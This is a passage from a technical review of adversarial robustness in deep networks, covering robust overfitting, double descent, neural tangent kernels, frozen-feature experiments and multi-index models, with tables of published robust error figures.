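Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarially trained deep networks become less robust on test data when training continues for too long. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the learning rate was first cut at epoch 100. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling. They named this robust overfitting. In standard training, test error usually keeps falling or levels off.

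The same pattern appeared on four image datasets under two kinds of attack. The table lists the lowest robust test error during training and the average over the last five epochs.

| Images and attack | Lowest robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
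| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 |

For ImageNet, they continued the training of networks that MadryLab had released, so those networks had been stopped at a favourable moment.

Using test error to choose when to stop training makes early stopping look slightly better than it is, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for that choice. An 18-layer ResNet selected this way had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with the lowest value reached during training, 46.7%.

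Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in training methods. TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES training to the end, its robust error rose from a best of 44.1% to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping had a robust error of 42.3%, using the same architecture and attack as the published TRADES result.

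These results agree with the linear prediction that a model should not fit its training data as closely as possible, but not with the idea that any form of regularisation is enough. In linear regression, a ridge penalty has much the same effect as early stopping. Rice and colleagues tuned several alternatives to early stopping on the 18-layer network at 8/255.

| Method | Lowest robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) |
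|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout (masking part of each image) | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images) | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Extra images with predicted labels | 40.2 | 47.1 |

With an ℓ2 penalty, the closest counterpart of ridge regression, robust error still rose by almost nine points after reaching its lowest point. Penalties strong enough to prevent the rise made the network fit too poorly. Only the combination of early stopping and the extra images clearly improved on early stopping alone. With those images, robust error fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch, but Rice and colleagues saw no severe overfitting.

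The best kind of penalty also depends on the attack. In a separate 2024 paper, Vilucchio and colleagues derived exact errors for regularised, adversarially trained linear classifiers and found that, when data are scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as the budget grows. This makes sense because an attack reduces the classifier's margin by ε times the dual norm of θ, so the harm from a penalty that controls the wrong norm grows with ε. Under an ℓ∞ attack, for example, the dual norm is the sum of absolute coefficients, which can be very large even when the ℓ2 norm is small. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) extended the question to deep networks, where the optimiser and the architecture favour some close fits over others without an explicit penalty. Its experiments suggest that this implicit preference also affects robust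 error. Rice and colleagues used only one budget for each norm and image dataset, so their results do not show whether overfitting gets worse as the budget grows.

### Peaks over width and peaks over training time

A network can fit its training set more closely if it is larger or trained for longer. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes error peaks in ordinary training as either width or training time increases. The peak over width appears across different networks trained with the same procedure, while the peak over time appears during the training of a single network.

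Under adversarial training, widening a network and training it longer affect robust error differently. Rice and colleagues trained WideResNets of many widths to convergence under an ℓ∞ attack. Final robust error followed a double-descent curve as width grew, and the largest networks did well despite overfitting. The lowest error reached during training kept falling as networks got wider, but at every width, training past that point raised robust error. According to Rice and colleagues, Nakkiran and colleagues had briefly noted the same difference for ℓ2 attacks in 2019.

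The peak over width is the closer counterpart of the peak in linear regression, because each point on both curves is a separate model at the end of its training. Deep networks therefore share the peak, although in robust error rather than the clean error of the regression curve. Both linear regression and the random-features model also predict that the peak moves towards larger models as the budget grows. The width curve of Rice and colleagues can't test this, because it covers a single type of attack at a fixed budget. A test would need to train the same range of widths to convergence at several budgets and compare the positions of the peaks.

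Early stopping would spoil such a test. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent is no longer expected under common practices such as early stopping, which may be why scaling studies of language models and vision transformers generally do not find it. This fits the curves of Rice and colleagues, where the peak appears in the final networks but not in the best ones. It also means that the scaling experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues, which used nearly every image only once and showed no peak, are weak evidence against the linear prediction.

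### Label noise created by the attack

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to label noise that adversarial training creates. A perturbed image keeps its original label, but it may no longer show that class as clearly. If people would call a perturbed photograph a cat 80% of the time and a dog 20% of the time, a training label of 100% cat is partly wrong, and a network that fits it exactly is fitting noise. The paper proposes replacing these labels with corrected versions of the model's own probabilities, and reports that this reduces robust overfitting.

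This account would explain why robust overfitting occurs even on datasets whose original labels are nearly all correct. It is plausible at 8/255, since Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks of that size can make some images unrecognisable. It also suggests that larger perturbations should cause more overfitting, because they create more noise.

But the linear results show that robust overfitting doesn't require label noise. In the classification problem of Donhauser and colleagues, an unrestricted attack with a budget of 0.1 moves about 8% of the inputs across the true boundary, so they have the wrong label during training. An attack that can only move inputs parallel to the boundary moves none across it. Training with either attack gave nearly the same robust error, and both led to overfitting.

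In the same problem, some label noise even helped. When Donhauser and colleagues flipped enough training labels that no linear rule could fit all the attacked examples, unregularised training returned a vector with lower robust error than the one it found with correct labels. A well-chosen ridge penalty still did better at every noise level, so they do not recommend adding wrong labels. But the result shows that the harm came from the particular exact fit that training produced.

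*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* also describes robust overfitting as the early part of a double descent over training time. On this view, robust error should fall again if training continues long enough. Rice and colleagues ran one of their learning-rate schedules for 500 epochs and still saw robust overfitting. A second descent, if there is one, may therefore come too late to be useful in practice.

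### When close fits do little harm

Other theoretical results show that a model can fit its perturbed training data and still be robust. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, for example, proves this for two-layer networks on suitable data with a moderate ℓ2 budget. Their robust training loss approaches zero even with noisy labels, while their robust test error stays close to the best possible.

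A simpler classifier shows how this can happen. The data come from two Gaussian classes in 100,000 dimensions, with unit variance in every direction and means 19.4 from the origin on opposite sides. The training set has 100 examples, 10 of them with flipped labels, and the weight vector is the average of yx over this set. Each example's own noise adds about 1,000 to its margin. Its class mean adds 300 if the label is correct and subtracts 300 if it is wrong, so even the mislabeled examples have margins of about 700. An attack with a budget of 4 lowers every margin by only about 140, so the classifier fits all the training labels under attack, including the wrong ones.

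The memorised noise does little harm on new inputs. The average margin is 300, with a standard deviation of about 35, and the attack again reduces it by 140. The classifier therefore gives the wrong class on only a few inputs in a million, and nearly all of its measured error comes from flipped test labels.

Three assumptions make the close fit harmless here. The classes are far apart compared with the spread of the data along the line between them, the budget is small compared with that distance, and the memorised noise is spread over so many directions that it has little effect on any new input. The linear problems in Donhauser and colleagues do not satisfy the first assumption. Their inputs form a single Gaussian cloud centred on the true boundary, so many inputs lie close to it, and an attacker can exploit even a small sideways component in θ. In Peng and Yang's theorem, training points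 lie within the attacker's reach, whereas the 100 examples above are hundreds of units apart.

Approximation theory gives a weaker guarantee for deep networks. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that infinitely many overparameterized classification networks can have arbitrarily small adversarial training error and still generalise well under attack. The result requires good-quality data, well-separated classes and a suitable perturbation level. The network size needed depends on how smooth the target function is, and a gap between robust training and test error is unavoidable.

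Their proof constructs such networks but does not show that gradient descent finds them. Donhauser and colleagues analysed the exact fits that gradient descent finds in linear models, so the two results are compatible. Robust overfitting in practice shows that ordinary training does not usually end at one of the good fits, even though photographs of different classes are well separated at the usual perturbation budgets.

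### Training that never repeats an example

*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) derives the full course of adversarial training for linear models under stochastic gradient descent. Each step draws a new example, computes its worst perturbation exactly and updates the weights. As the dimension grows, the random learning curve approaches a deterministic curve described by a system of differential equations.

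For squared loss, adversarial training turns out to behave like ordinary least squares with a learning rate and a ridge penalty that change during training. The equivalence holds for the robust error up to constants that do not depend on the dimension. The average update shows where the two changes come from. Let the inputs be independent with unit variance, let s² be the clean error, and write R = ‖θ‖/s. The average gradient of half the worst-case squared loss is then

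(1 + √(2/π) · εR)(θ − θ₀) + (√(2/π) · ε/R + ε²)θ.

The first bracket multiplies the ordinary least-squares gradient, so it effectively changes the learning rate. The second is the strength of a ridge penalty. Both depend on the current weights only through R, which Sabelli identifies as the key quantity for the dynamics.

With signal and noise equal to one and a budget of 0.5, R is 1 at the true vector θ₀, where the multiplier is 1.40 and the penalty 0.65. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero, which lowers R and strengthens the penalty. This pull balances the pull towards θ₀ at 0.52θ₀, where the multiplier is 1.19 and the penalty 1.10. The same vector minimises robust error with unlimited data, and training with a small learning rate leads to it.

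Sabelli also found that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimiser, even without label noise. In ordinary noiseless least squares, a small enough constant rate does. This is probably because every example has zero gradient at the noiseless least-squares solution, so the random part of the updates disappears there. Under attack, individual examples still push the weights in different directions at the solution.

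These dynamics cannot produce robust overfitting. Each new example is independent of the current weights, so its loss before the update is an unbiased estimate of the robust test error. The training loss, measured this way, therefore rises and falls with the test loss on average. A learning rate that is too high can raise both, but the training loss cannot keep falling while the test loss rises. Robust overfitting requires training to reuse examples that the weights already depend on, as when a network trains on the same 50,000 photographs for 200 epochs.

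## Networks with frozen features compared with networks that learn them

In the exactly solved models, the features are fixed and training only sets their weights. The features are the input coordinates in linear regression and the outputs of a frozen first layer in the random-features model. Training a deep network also changes the features, so the network can resist attacks in ways that are impossible in the solvable models.

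### The input gradient of a two-layer network

To first order, an ℓ2 attack with budget ε can change a model's output by ε times the length of the input gradient. In a linear model, this gradient is the same vector θ at every input. A two-layer network with activation σ, first-layer vectors w₁, …, w_m and output weights a₁, …, a_m has the gradient

∇f(x) = a₁σ′(w₁·x)w₁ + … + a_m σ′(w_m·x)w_m.

Each term is the product of an output weight, a slope and a direction. With ReLUs, only the neurons active at x contribute, so the gradient depends on the input. The table shows which factors training can change.

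| Type of training | Output weights | Slopes at a given input | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | change | fixed | fixed |
| Lazy training | fixed or change slightly | fixed for nearly all neurons | change slightly |
| Feature learning | change | change | change |

Suppose the true rule is x·β, where β has length 1. A ReLU network that can learn the directions of its neurons needs only two neurons to compute this rule exactly, with directions β and −β and output weights 1 and −1. The network's gradient with respect to x is β everywhere, so it is no more vulnerable to attack than the true rule.

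A network with frozen random directions needs at least d neurons to build β from them. The combination is imperfect because a different half of the neurons is active at each input. With 2d neurons, the smallest output weights that give an average gradient of β produce a gradient of length 1.41 and add 0.36 to the clean error. With 11d neurons, the length falls to 1.05 and the added error to 0.04. Wide random-features networks can therefore come close to the true rule, although Hassani and Javanmard's curves show that adversarial training does not bring them close to it.

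Frozen features keep the training problem convex. For a fixed perturbation, the usual losses are convex functions of the output weights, and taking the maximum over perturbations preserves convexity. The proofs of the exact formulas rely on this convexity. When training can also change the features, the problem is no longer convex, and the result can depend on the starting weights and the learning rate.

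### Lazy training and the tangent kernel

Lazy training changes every weight, but only slightly. In a very wide network with suitable random starting weights w₀ and a small learning rate, the total change Δ is small enough to replace the network by its first-order expansion,

f(x; w₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇_w f(x; w₀) · Δ.

This is a linear model in Δ. Its features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, computed before training starts. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of the feature vectors of two inputs,

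K(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x; w₀) · ∇_w f(x′; w₀).

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output at another. For an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network that trains only its first layer, the kernel is x·x′(½ − φ/2π), where φ is the angle between the inputs x and x′. For inputs of length 1, it equals ½ if they are identical, 1/6 if they are 60 degrees apart and 0 if they are at right angles. Training this model to convergence with squared loss amounts to regression with a kernel that does not depend on the labels.

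Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, attacked wide two-layer networks using the tangent kernel instead of their trained weights. The networks had been trained without an adversary to classify MNIST digits or to tell cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. Perturbations computed from the kernel lowered accuracy about as much as those computed from the networks themselves, eventually to zero. The tangent kernel therefore predicts well how vulnerable networks are when they train lazily.

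### Adversarial training close to the random start

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved that networks in the lazy regime are vulnerable to adversarial attack whatever algorithm trains them, including adversarial training. They study two-layer ReLU networks with fixed output weights of ±1/√m and inputs of length 1. The lazy regime contains every such network whose first-layer weight vectors all lie within C₀/√m of their random starting points, for some constant C₀. If the width m is at least of order d^2.4 but not too close to exponential in d, one gradient step on the input, of length of order 1/√d, flips the predicted label of nearly any input. If inputs are rescaled to length √d, as in the linear models, the step has constant length, which is the same scale as the linear theory's perturbation budget.

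The vulnerability comes from the random function that the network computes before training. Its output is of order one, but its gradient has a length of about √(d/2). When d is large, weights that stay within the allowed distance can change this gradient by only a small fraction of √d, so training cannot remove the vulnerability.

Wang and colleagues tested this on the digits 0 and 1, using PGD training and moving the weights back into the allowed region after every step. With 1,000 neurons and C₀ = 10, robust accuracy fell sharply to zero once the perturbation was longer than about 5/√d. A rough calculation gives a similar threshold. About half of the neurons are active at any input, so training can raise the output by at most C₀/2 = 5. With a gradient of length √(d/2), a perturbation of length 7/√d can cancel that increase. When the weights could move slightly further than 25/√m, training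 at d = 784 produced networks that fully resisted perturbations of length 0.2.

The constant C₀ limits both what the network can learn and how robust it can be. If the inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, the learned part of the output has a typical size of at most C₀/(2√d). With C₀ = 10 and d = 784, this is 0.18, compared with 0.71 for the random starting output, so the network would classify little better than chance even without an attack. Images of zeros and ones instead differ strongly along a few directions, which is presumably why the networks that Wang and colleagues trained without an adversary had test errors below 1%.

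*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) seems to contradict this result. It proves that adversarial training can bring a wide two-layer network to a low robust training loss while the weights stay close to their random initial values. The two theorems probably differ in how far they let the weights move, since a distance that grows with the number of examples would fall outside Wang and colleagues' lazy regime.

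### Gradients after standard training

Pairing each neuron with a copy that has the opposite output weight removes the random starting function. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* uses this construction for the tangent model and starts the random-features model from zero output weights. Both models then train without an adversary until they fit the labels exactly.

The paper measures sensitivity, which is the length of the input times the length of the gradient. This matters for an attacker who can move each input by a fixed fraction of its length, which is √d times further than the budgets in the linear theory. For random features and noisy labels, sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6) however wide the network is, if n is well below d^(3/2). For tangent features with an even activation function, such as squaring, it is at most of order √(nd/N), up to logarithms, where N is the number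 of trained parameters. This matches Bubeck and Sellke's lower bound, so about nd parameters are enough to keep sensitivity bounded. The proof requires the number of neurons to be at least of order n and at most of order d, which rules out training sets much larger than the input dimension.

These theorems assume different activations as well as different features, so they do not show that tangent features are more robust than random ones. The negative result requires an activation with a nonzero average slope, which gives every feature a linear part. In experiments on synthetic data, both models' sensitivity levelled off as width grew with the tanh activation but kept falling with squaring. The difference between the activations was still visible on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

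A model can also have low sensitivity because it has not learned the rule. The true linear predictor x·θ₀ has a sensitivity of √d, or about 55 at CIFAR-10's dimension, so it counts as non-robust by this measure. A tangent model with an even activation gives the same output for x and −x, so it cannot learn a linear rule.

*On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) also analyses a network that learns its directions. The target is the quadratic function x·Bx, shifted to have mean zero, where the matrix B has no negative eigenvalues. The network squares the output of each neuron and trains on unlimited data without an adversary. Gradient descent then finds the best approximation to B that m neurons can represent.

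Let s be the share of the sum of squared eigenvalues of B that comes from the m largest. The network's average squared gradient length is s times that of the true function, and its test error is (1 − s) times that of a constant prediction. If all eigenvalues are equal, a network with d/2 neurons has s = ½. With d neurons, the error is zero and the gradient matches the true function's. Adding more neurons changes neither, so extra width does no harm here.

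The measure describes very small perturbations and involves no particular budget. Because the data are unlimited, the result cannot separate the benefit of learned features from that of having enough examples. Dohmatob and Bietti also found that badly scaled random starting weights can make lazily trained networks less robust, which fits Wang and colleagues' explanation. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that standard training on limited, noisy data can also leave lazy networks vulnerable, even when overfitting does little harm on clean inputs.

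### Why width helps in random deep networks

*Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki) analyses the first steps of adversarial training in deep networks with random weights. It uses mean-field theory, which treats the weights of very wide layers as independent random variables and follows their variance from layer to layer. The training loss is the ordinary loss plus the largest change an attack can cause in the output, much like the TRADES loss.

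If each weight in a ReLU network with L layers of width m has variance 2ω/m, an attack of size ε can change the output by at most a constant times εω^(L/2). Training lowers this bound by shrinking the weights. At the usual starting value ω = 1, the fraction by which ω falls in a given time is proportional to ε/m, so the weights shrink more slowly in wider networks.

In networks without shortcut connections, the shrinkage compounds across layers and weakens the training signal. The squared gradient of the loss is multiplied by ω at every layer on its way back to the input. If ω falls from 1 to 0.9, 12% of the squared gradient remains after 20 layers. Doubling the width halves the fall, so ω is 0.95 and 36% remains.

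Kumano and colleagues trained such networks on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. A 20-layer network of width 256 could not fit the training data, but one of width 512 could. Standard training reached high accuracy at every width and depth they tried. In their theory, residual networks remain trainable because shortcuts carry the signal past each layer.

Random weights alone therefore do not determine whether width helps. In both the mean-field theory and the random-features model, a wider network fits the perturbed training data more easily, but in the random-features model this can raise robust test error. The mean-field theory does not predict test error and assumes that the weights are still close to their random starting values. However, Kumano and colleagues report experiments in which width also strongly affected robustness after full training.

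### Robust features and the changing kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe split the prediction of a fixed tangent kernel into one feature per eigenvector of the kernel matrix on the training set, and measured how accurately each feature alone classified clean and attacked images. Features with large eigenvalues, which gradient descent learns first, tended to be robust. Many features with smaller eigenvalues predicted the label well on clean images but failed under attack.

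This suggests keeping only the robust features, as adversarial training does in the linear classifier of Tsipras and colleagues. Tsilivis and Kempe tried this with the features of a fixed kernel. It gave some robustness on cars and aeroplanes, but on all ten MNIST digits they could not get useful accuracy without giving up robustness.

In networks of practical size, the kernel changes during training. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked these changes by recomputing the kernel from the current weights of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Under adversarial training, the kernel moved further from its starting point than under standard training, but it settled much earlier and its overall size stayed far smaller.

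In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues found that the kernel of an 18-layer ResNet came close to its final form within about 30 of 100 epochs, under both benign training and adversarial training with a budget of 4/255, but that the two led to different kernels. Attacks computed from the kernel at initialisation had no effect on fully trained networks, in contrast to Tsilivis and Kempe's result for lazily trained ones. Theories based on the initial kernel may therefore explain little about adversarial examples for practical networks.

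Tsilivis and Kempe found that the 20 largest eigenvalues of the adversarial kernel hold more of its weight than under standard training, while Loo and colleagues found that the kernel has a higher effective rank, meaning that its eigenvalues are more evenly spread. Both can be true because the first measure squares the eigenvalues and so depends mostly on the largest, while the second also reflects the many small ones.

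Once the kernel has settled, training is close to linear again, but with learned features. A linear model with those features might describe robust overfitting well in the networks of Rice and colleagues if their kernel had also settled before the overfitting began. That is uncertain, because their learning rate dropped just before the overfitting and their budget was larger. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023), which followed the kernel over 200 epochs, also argues that earlier studies covered only early training and that the kernel can change later.

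### Training on a frozen kernel

Loo and colleagues tested how much the source of the features matters. They trained the ResNet on CIFAR-10 with an adversary, trained it without one, or left it at its random initialization. They then froze its tangent features, discarded its output and trained a new linear model on those features for 100 epochs, so the original network could contribute only through its features. They trained the linear model on either clean or attacked images, and the test attack was PGD at 4/255. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

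| Features frozen after | Clean, trained on clean images | Robust, trained on clean images | Clean, trained on attacked images | Robust, trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.11 | 0.00 | 10.46 | 6.27 |
| 100 epochs of standard training | 85.06 | 41.41 | 84.85 | 76.15 |
| 100 epochs of adversarial training | 79.65 | 55.46 | 81.23 | 57.50 |

Ordinary adversarial training of the whole network gave 81.58% clean and 51.77% robust accuracy.

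The first row is closest to the solvable models with random features. Adversarial training on the initial features was about as accurate as guessing, although clean training on the same features did better. The linear models similarly return a predictor that ignores its input when the attack is too strong for their features. With features from a trained network, a model that was also linear in its weights performed about as well as a full network or better. The random features therefore did much more harm than linearity in the weights. These models are still nonlinear in the image, so their input gradients vary from image to image.

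Features from adversarial training made the linear model robust even though it was never trained on attacked images. More surprisingly, features from standard training also made it robust, although the network that supplied them had almost no robust accuracy. Loo and colleagues suggest that this network's output still reflects fragile features from early in training because the network had already fitted the data by the time its features became more robust.

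The 76.15% figure calls for more caution, because Loo and colleagues have no firm explanation for it and note that PGD, which was designed to fool ordinary networks, may be weaker against these linear models. Another of their experiments raises the same doubt. They took features from a network after 10 epochs of adversarial training and continued training on clean images. Robust accuracy was 62.09% with the features frozen, but 44.99% with a small learning rate and features free to change. Yet the kernel had hardly moved; its distance from the frozen kernel was 0.014, where 0 means the two are identical up to scale. That small change may have made the features fragile, or PGD may be overestimating the frozen model's robustness.

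Tsilivis and Kempe saw no comparable gain when they froze the features of their smaller network partway through adversarial training and continued training on attacked images. Training appeared to stagnate but did not collapse, and freezing the features earlier left a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy. They used a larger perturbation budget, 8/255, but when Loo and colleagues repeated their own experiments at that budget, clean training on adversarially learned features still reached 49.15% robust accuracy, compared with 35.80% for ordinary adversarial training. Those results were also measured with PGD, so confirming the advantage of frozen features would require testing with attacks that do not use gradients.

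## Learning the few directions that matter, and what that does to robust error

Suppose the target is u·x, where u has length 1, and training returns u plus an error of length s orthogonal to u. The learned vector has length √(1 + s²), so an ℓ2 attacker with budget ε can change the output by up to ε√(1 + s²), compared with ε if training had returned exactly u. At s = 1, the maximum change is 41% larger.

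Least squares makes an error of this size with two examples per dimension and both signal and noise equal to one. At a test budget of 0.5, its robust error is 4.10, compared with 2.05 for u itself. Much of the increase comes from clean error, which doubles from 1 to 2, but the longer weight vector accounts for 0.72 of it.

A network can avoid the error component if its first layer passes on only u·x. Perturbations orthogonal to u then have no effect, and training has to estimate one coefficient instead of d. With 2,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, this reduces the excess clean error from 1 to about 0.0005. Fixed random features can't do this, because almost all of their directions are nearly orthogonal to u. A network with 2d random neurons has a gradient of length 1.41, so an attacker can change its output as much as when s = 1.

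### Targets that depend on a few directions

In a multi-index model, the average response depends on the input only through k directions,

E[y | x] = g(u₁·x, …, u_k·x),

where k is much smaller than d. Gaussian linear regression is the case with one direction and g(z) = z. Statisticians have studied such models for decades, and the *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) describes how they have also become a model of feature learning, which here means estimating the relevant directions from data.

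Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2024), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, proved that an ℓ2 adversary does not change which directions a network should learn if the response and the k relevant coordinates are independent of the other d − k coordinates. Under this condition and squared loss, some function of the relevant coordinates alone has a robust error at least as low as any other predictor's.

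The proof takes an arbitrary predictor f and averages its output over the irrelevant coordinates, which gives a function h of the relevant ones. The worst attack on h moves only relevant coordinates. If the attacker uses the same perturbation against f, the output of f still averages to the output of h, because the irrelevant coordinates are independent of everything the attacker used to choose it. Squared loss is convex, so the average loss of f's varying output is at least the loss of h's constant output. The worst attack on f causes at least as much loss as this one. The convexity step uses no other property of the loss, so it would also work for logistic loss, but it does not carry over to the share of wrong labels.

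The best robust function h usually differs from g. For a linear target with unit noise and a budget of 0.5, the best robust linear predictor is 0.52u·x. Learning the right direction removes the error caused by the wrong ones, but clean and robust error still conflict with infinite data.

### Standard features with a robust second layer

Guided by the theorem, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues train a two-layer network in two phases. They train the first layer without an adversary, using an existing method that provably finds the relevant directions. They then freeze that layer, draw random biases, and train the output weights adversarially on new examples, with a limit on the length of the weight vector.

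The number of examples needed in the second phase does not depend on d. Finding the directions takes most of the examples, and standard learning has to find them too. For Gaussian inputs and a polynomial of one direction, the total is of order d, up to logarithms, for a fixed budget and a fixed tolerance above the best robust error. For polynomials of several directions, the guarantee requires order d² examples and assumes a condition that makes all directions learnable at once. At CIFAR-10's dimension, these totals are about 3,000 and 9.4 million examples, ignoring constants.

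Functions without a linear part can be harder to learn. If y = (u·x)² − 1, for example, the average of yx is zero, so it gives no information about u. The information exponent measures this difficulty as the lowest degree above zero in g's expansion in Hermite polynomials (z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on). For information exponent s, the guarantee that Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues cite for ReLU networks requires on the order of dˢ examples, although other algorithms need fewer.

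The paper's conclusion that robust learning is as easy as standard learning therefore concerns only dimension, and the bounds depend heavily on other quantities. For a quadratic target and a ReLU network, doubling a budget that is already above 1 multiplies the second-phase bound by 256. For general smooth functions of one direction, halving the tolerance can multiply it by about four million. These are upper bounds, and according to the paper, a more careful analysis could improve the dependence on the tolerance.

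Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can need far more data. Their result seems to contradict this one because the two papers set different standards for clean performance. In their Gaussian classification problem, a vector learned from a single example is already fairly accurate on clean inputs, although its correlation with the true direction is only 0.13 at d = 3,072. Aligning it well enough to resist attack takes more examples. In regression, low clean error already requires good alignment, so robustness requires few additional examples.

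The theorem is also relevant to the harm from width in the random-features model. It requires a minimum number of neurons but sets no maximum, and the number of examples it requires grows only logarithmically with width. Extra neurons can do little harm when enough of them point in relevant directions and the output weights have a limited length. The theorem does not separate the effects of these two conditions, and a strong enough penalty on the output weights would also limit the harm in the random-features model.

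### Experiments with the two-phase method

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues compared training methods on networks with 100 neurons and 100 input dimensions, at an ℓ2 budget of 1. The targets were a ReLU, a tanh and a quadratic function of one input direction. Networks whose first layer started at the true direction reached considerably lower robust test error than networks with all layers adversarially trained from a random start. Standard training before adversarial training also lowered the error considerably, even though it found the direction imperfectly.

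Every update used several hundred new examples, so overfitting to a fixed training set cannot explain why full adversarial training did worse. Slow optimisation might explain it, because the curves don't count the standard training that the two-phase networks had already received. The attack also used signed gradient steps, which suit an ℓ∞ budget better than an ℓ2 one. Against a linear predictor with randomly spread weights, such an attack achieves only about 80% of the worst-case change in output, so the measured robust errors are probably somewhat low for every method.

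A second experiment used a convolutional network on MNIST and an ℓ∞ attack, neither of which the theorem covers. One version had 11 epochs of adversarial training. The other had 10 epochs of standard training, then 10 epochs of adversarial training that updated all layers. Both versions used roughly the same amount of compute.

| Training | Robust accuracy at 0.2 (%) | At 0.3 (%) | At 0.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
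| Adversarial only | 91 | 82 | 69 |
| Standard, then adversarial | 93.8 | 87.2 | 75.3 |

At a budget of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues had reached more than 89% and Raghunathan and colleagues 91%, so both networks here were probably still improving. The gain may come from faster early learning rather than better final features.

The closest test on photographs is Loo and colleagues' linear model on frozen features from standard training. Its 76% robust accuracy would strongly support the two-phase method if it held under attacks other than PGD.

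### Where the relevant directions are not enough

The proof does not work for an ℓ∞ attack. The most effective ℓ∞ perturbation against u·x changes each coordinate by ε, with the sign of the corresponding entry of u. Unless those entries all have the same absolute value, this also moves the input perpendicular to u. A predictor can then gain by responding to directions other than u.

For u = (0.8, 0.6, 0, …, 0), standard Gaussian inputs, unit label noise and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, the best linear predictor is about (0.57, 0.37, 0, …, 0). Each nonzero entry is 0.23 smaller than in u, which tilts the vector about four degrees towards its larger entry. An ℓ2 adversary would shrink both entries by the same factor. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues present a counterexample of this kind with noiseless labels and a small budget, but a direct calculation shows that without noise u remains optimal until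 ε√d passes about 0.80, if all d of its entries are nonzero. With noise, any positive budget tilts the predictor. Their paper leaves open which directions are best under ℓ∞ attacks in general.

Correlated inputs cause a similar problem even under an ℓ2 attack. For a linear target, the best robust predictor multiplies u's component along each principal direction of the inputs by v/(v + c), where v is the variance in that direction and c is a constant that depends on the budget. At c = 1, the component along a direction with variance 4 keeps 80% of its weight, and the component along a direction with variance 1 keeps 50%. The optimal vector therefore turns towards high-variance directions unless u is itself a principal direction. Most of the deep-network experiments used photographs, where the theorem's assumption is least plausible. Photographs have very unequal variances, and there is no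 reason to expect their relevant features to be independent of the rest of the image.

### Inputs with few latent dimensions

Inputs in a multi-index model still vary in all d dimensions. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, instead studied classification in which a few hidden variables generate the inputs. Each input is x = φ(Wz), where z contains the k hidden variables, W is a fixed d × k matrix, and φ is an increasing function applied to every coordinate. The label depends only on z. In one version, each class has its own Gaussian distribution of z. In the other, the probability of each label depends on a weighted sum of z's coordinates, as in logistic regression.

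They considered the classifier with the lowest possible clean error and proved that its robust error approaches its clean error as d grows, if

ε · d^(1/2 − 1/p) / σ_min → 0.

Here the attack is measured in the ℓ_p norm with p ≥ 2, and σ_min is the smallest distance Wz can move when z moves by 1. The classifier is then nearly optimal for both errors.

If the attack is ℓ2, φ(t) = t, each input coordinate has unit noise variance, and W stretches all directions equally, then σ_min is √(d/k), so a perturbation of length ε can shift the classifier's estimate of z by at most ε√(k/d). The table gives the resulting errors at ε = 1 for two equally common Gaussian classes whose means in z lie at distance 1 from the origin.

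| d/k | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 4 | 16% | 31% |
| 25 | 16% | 21% |
| 100 | 16% | 18% |

The conflict shrinks because the attack weakens relative to the signal. If the attack budget grew like √(d/k), the gap would remain. In the infinite-data regression problem, by contrast, the attacker can always shift the output by a fixed fraction of the signal.

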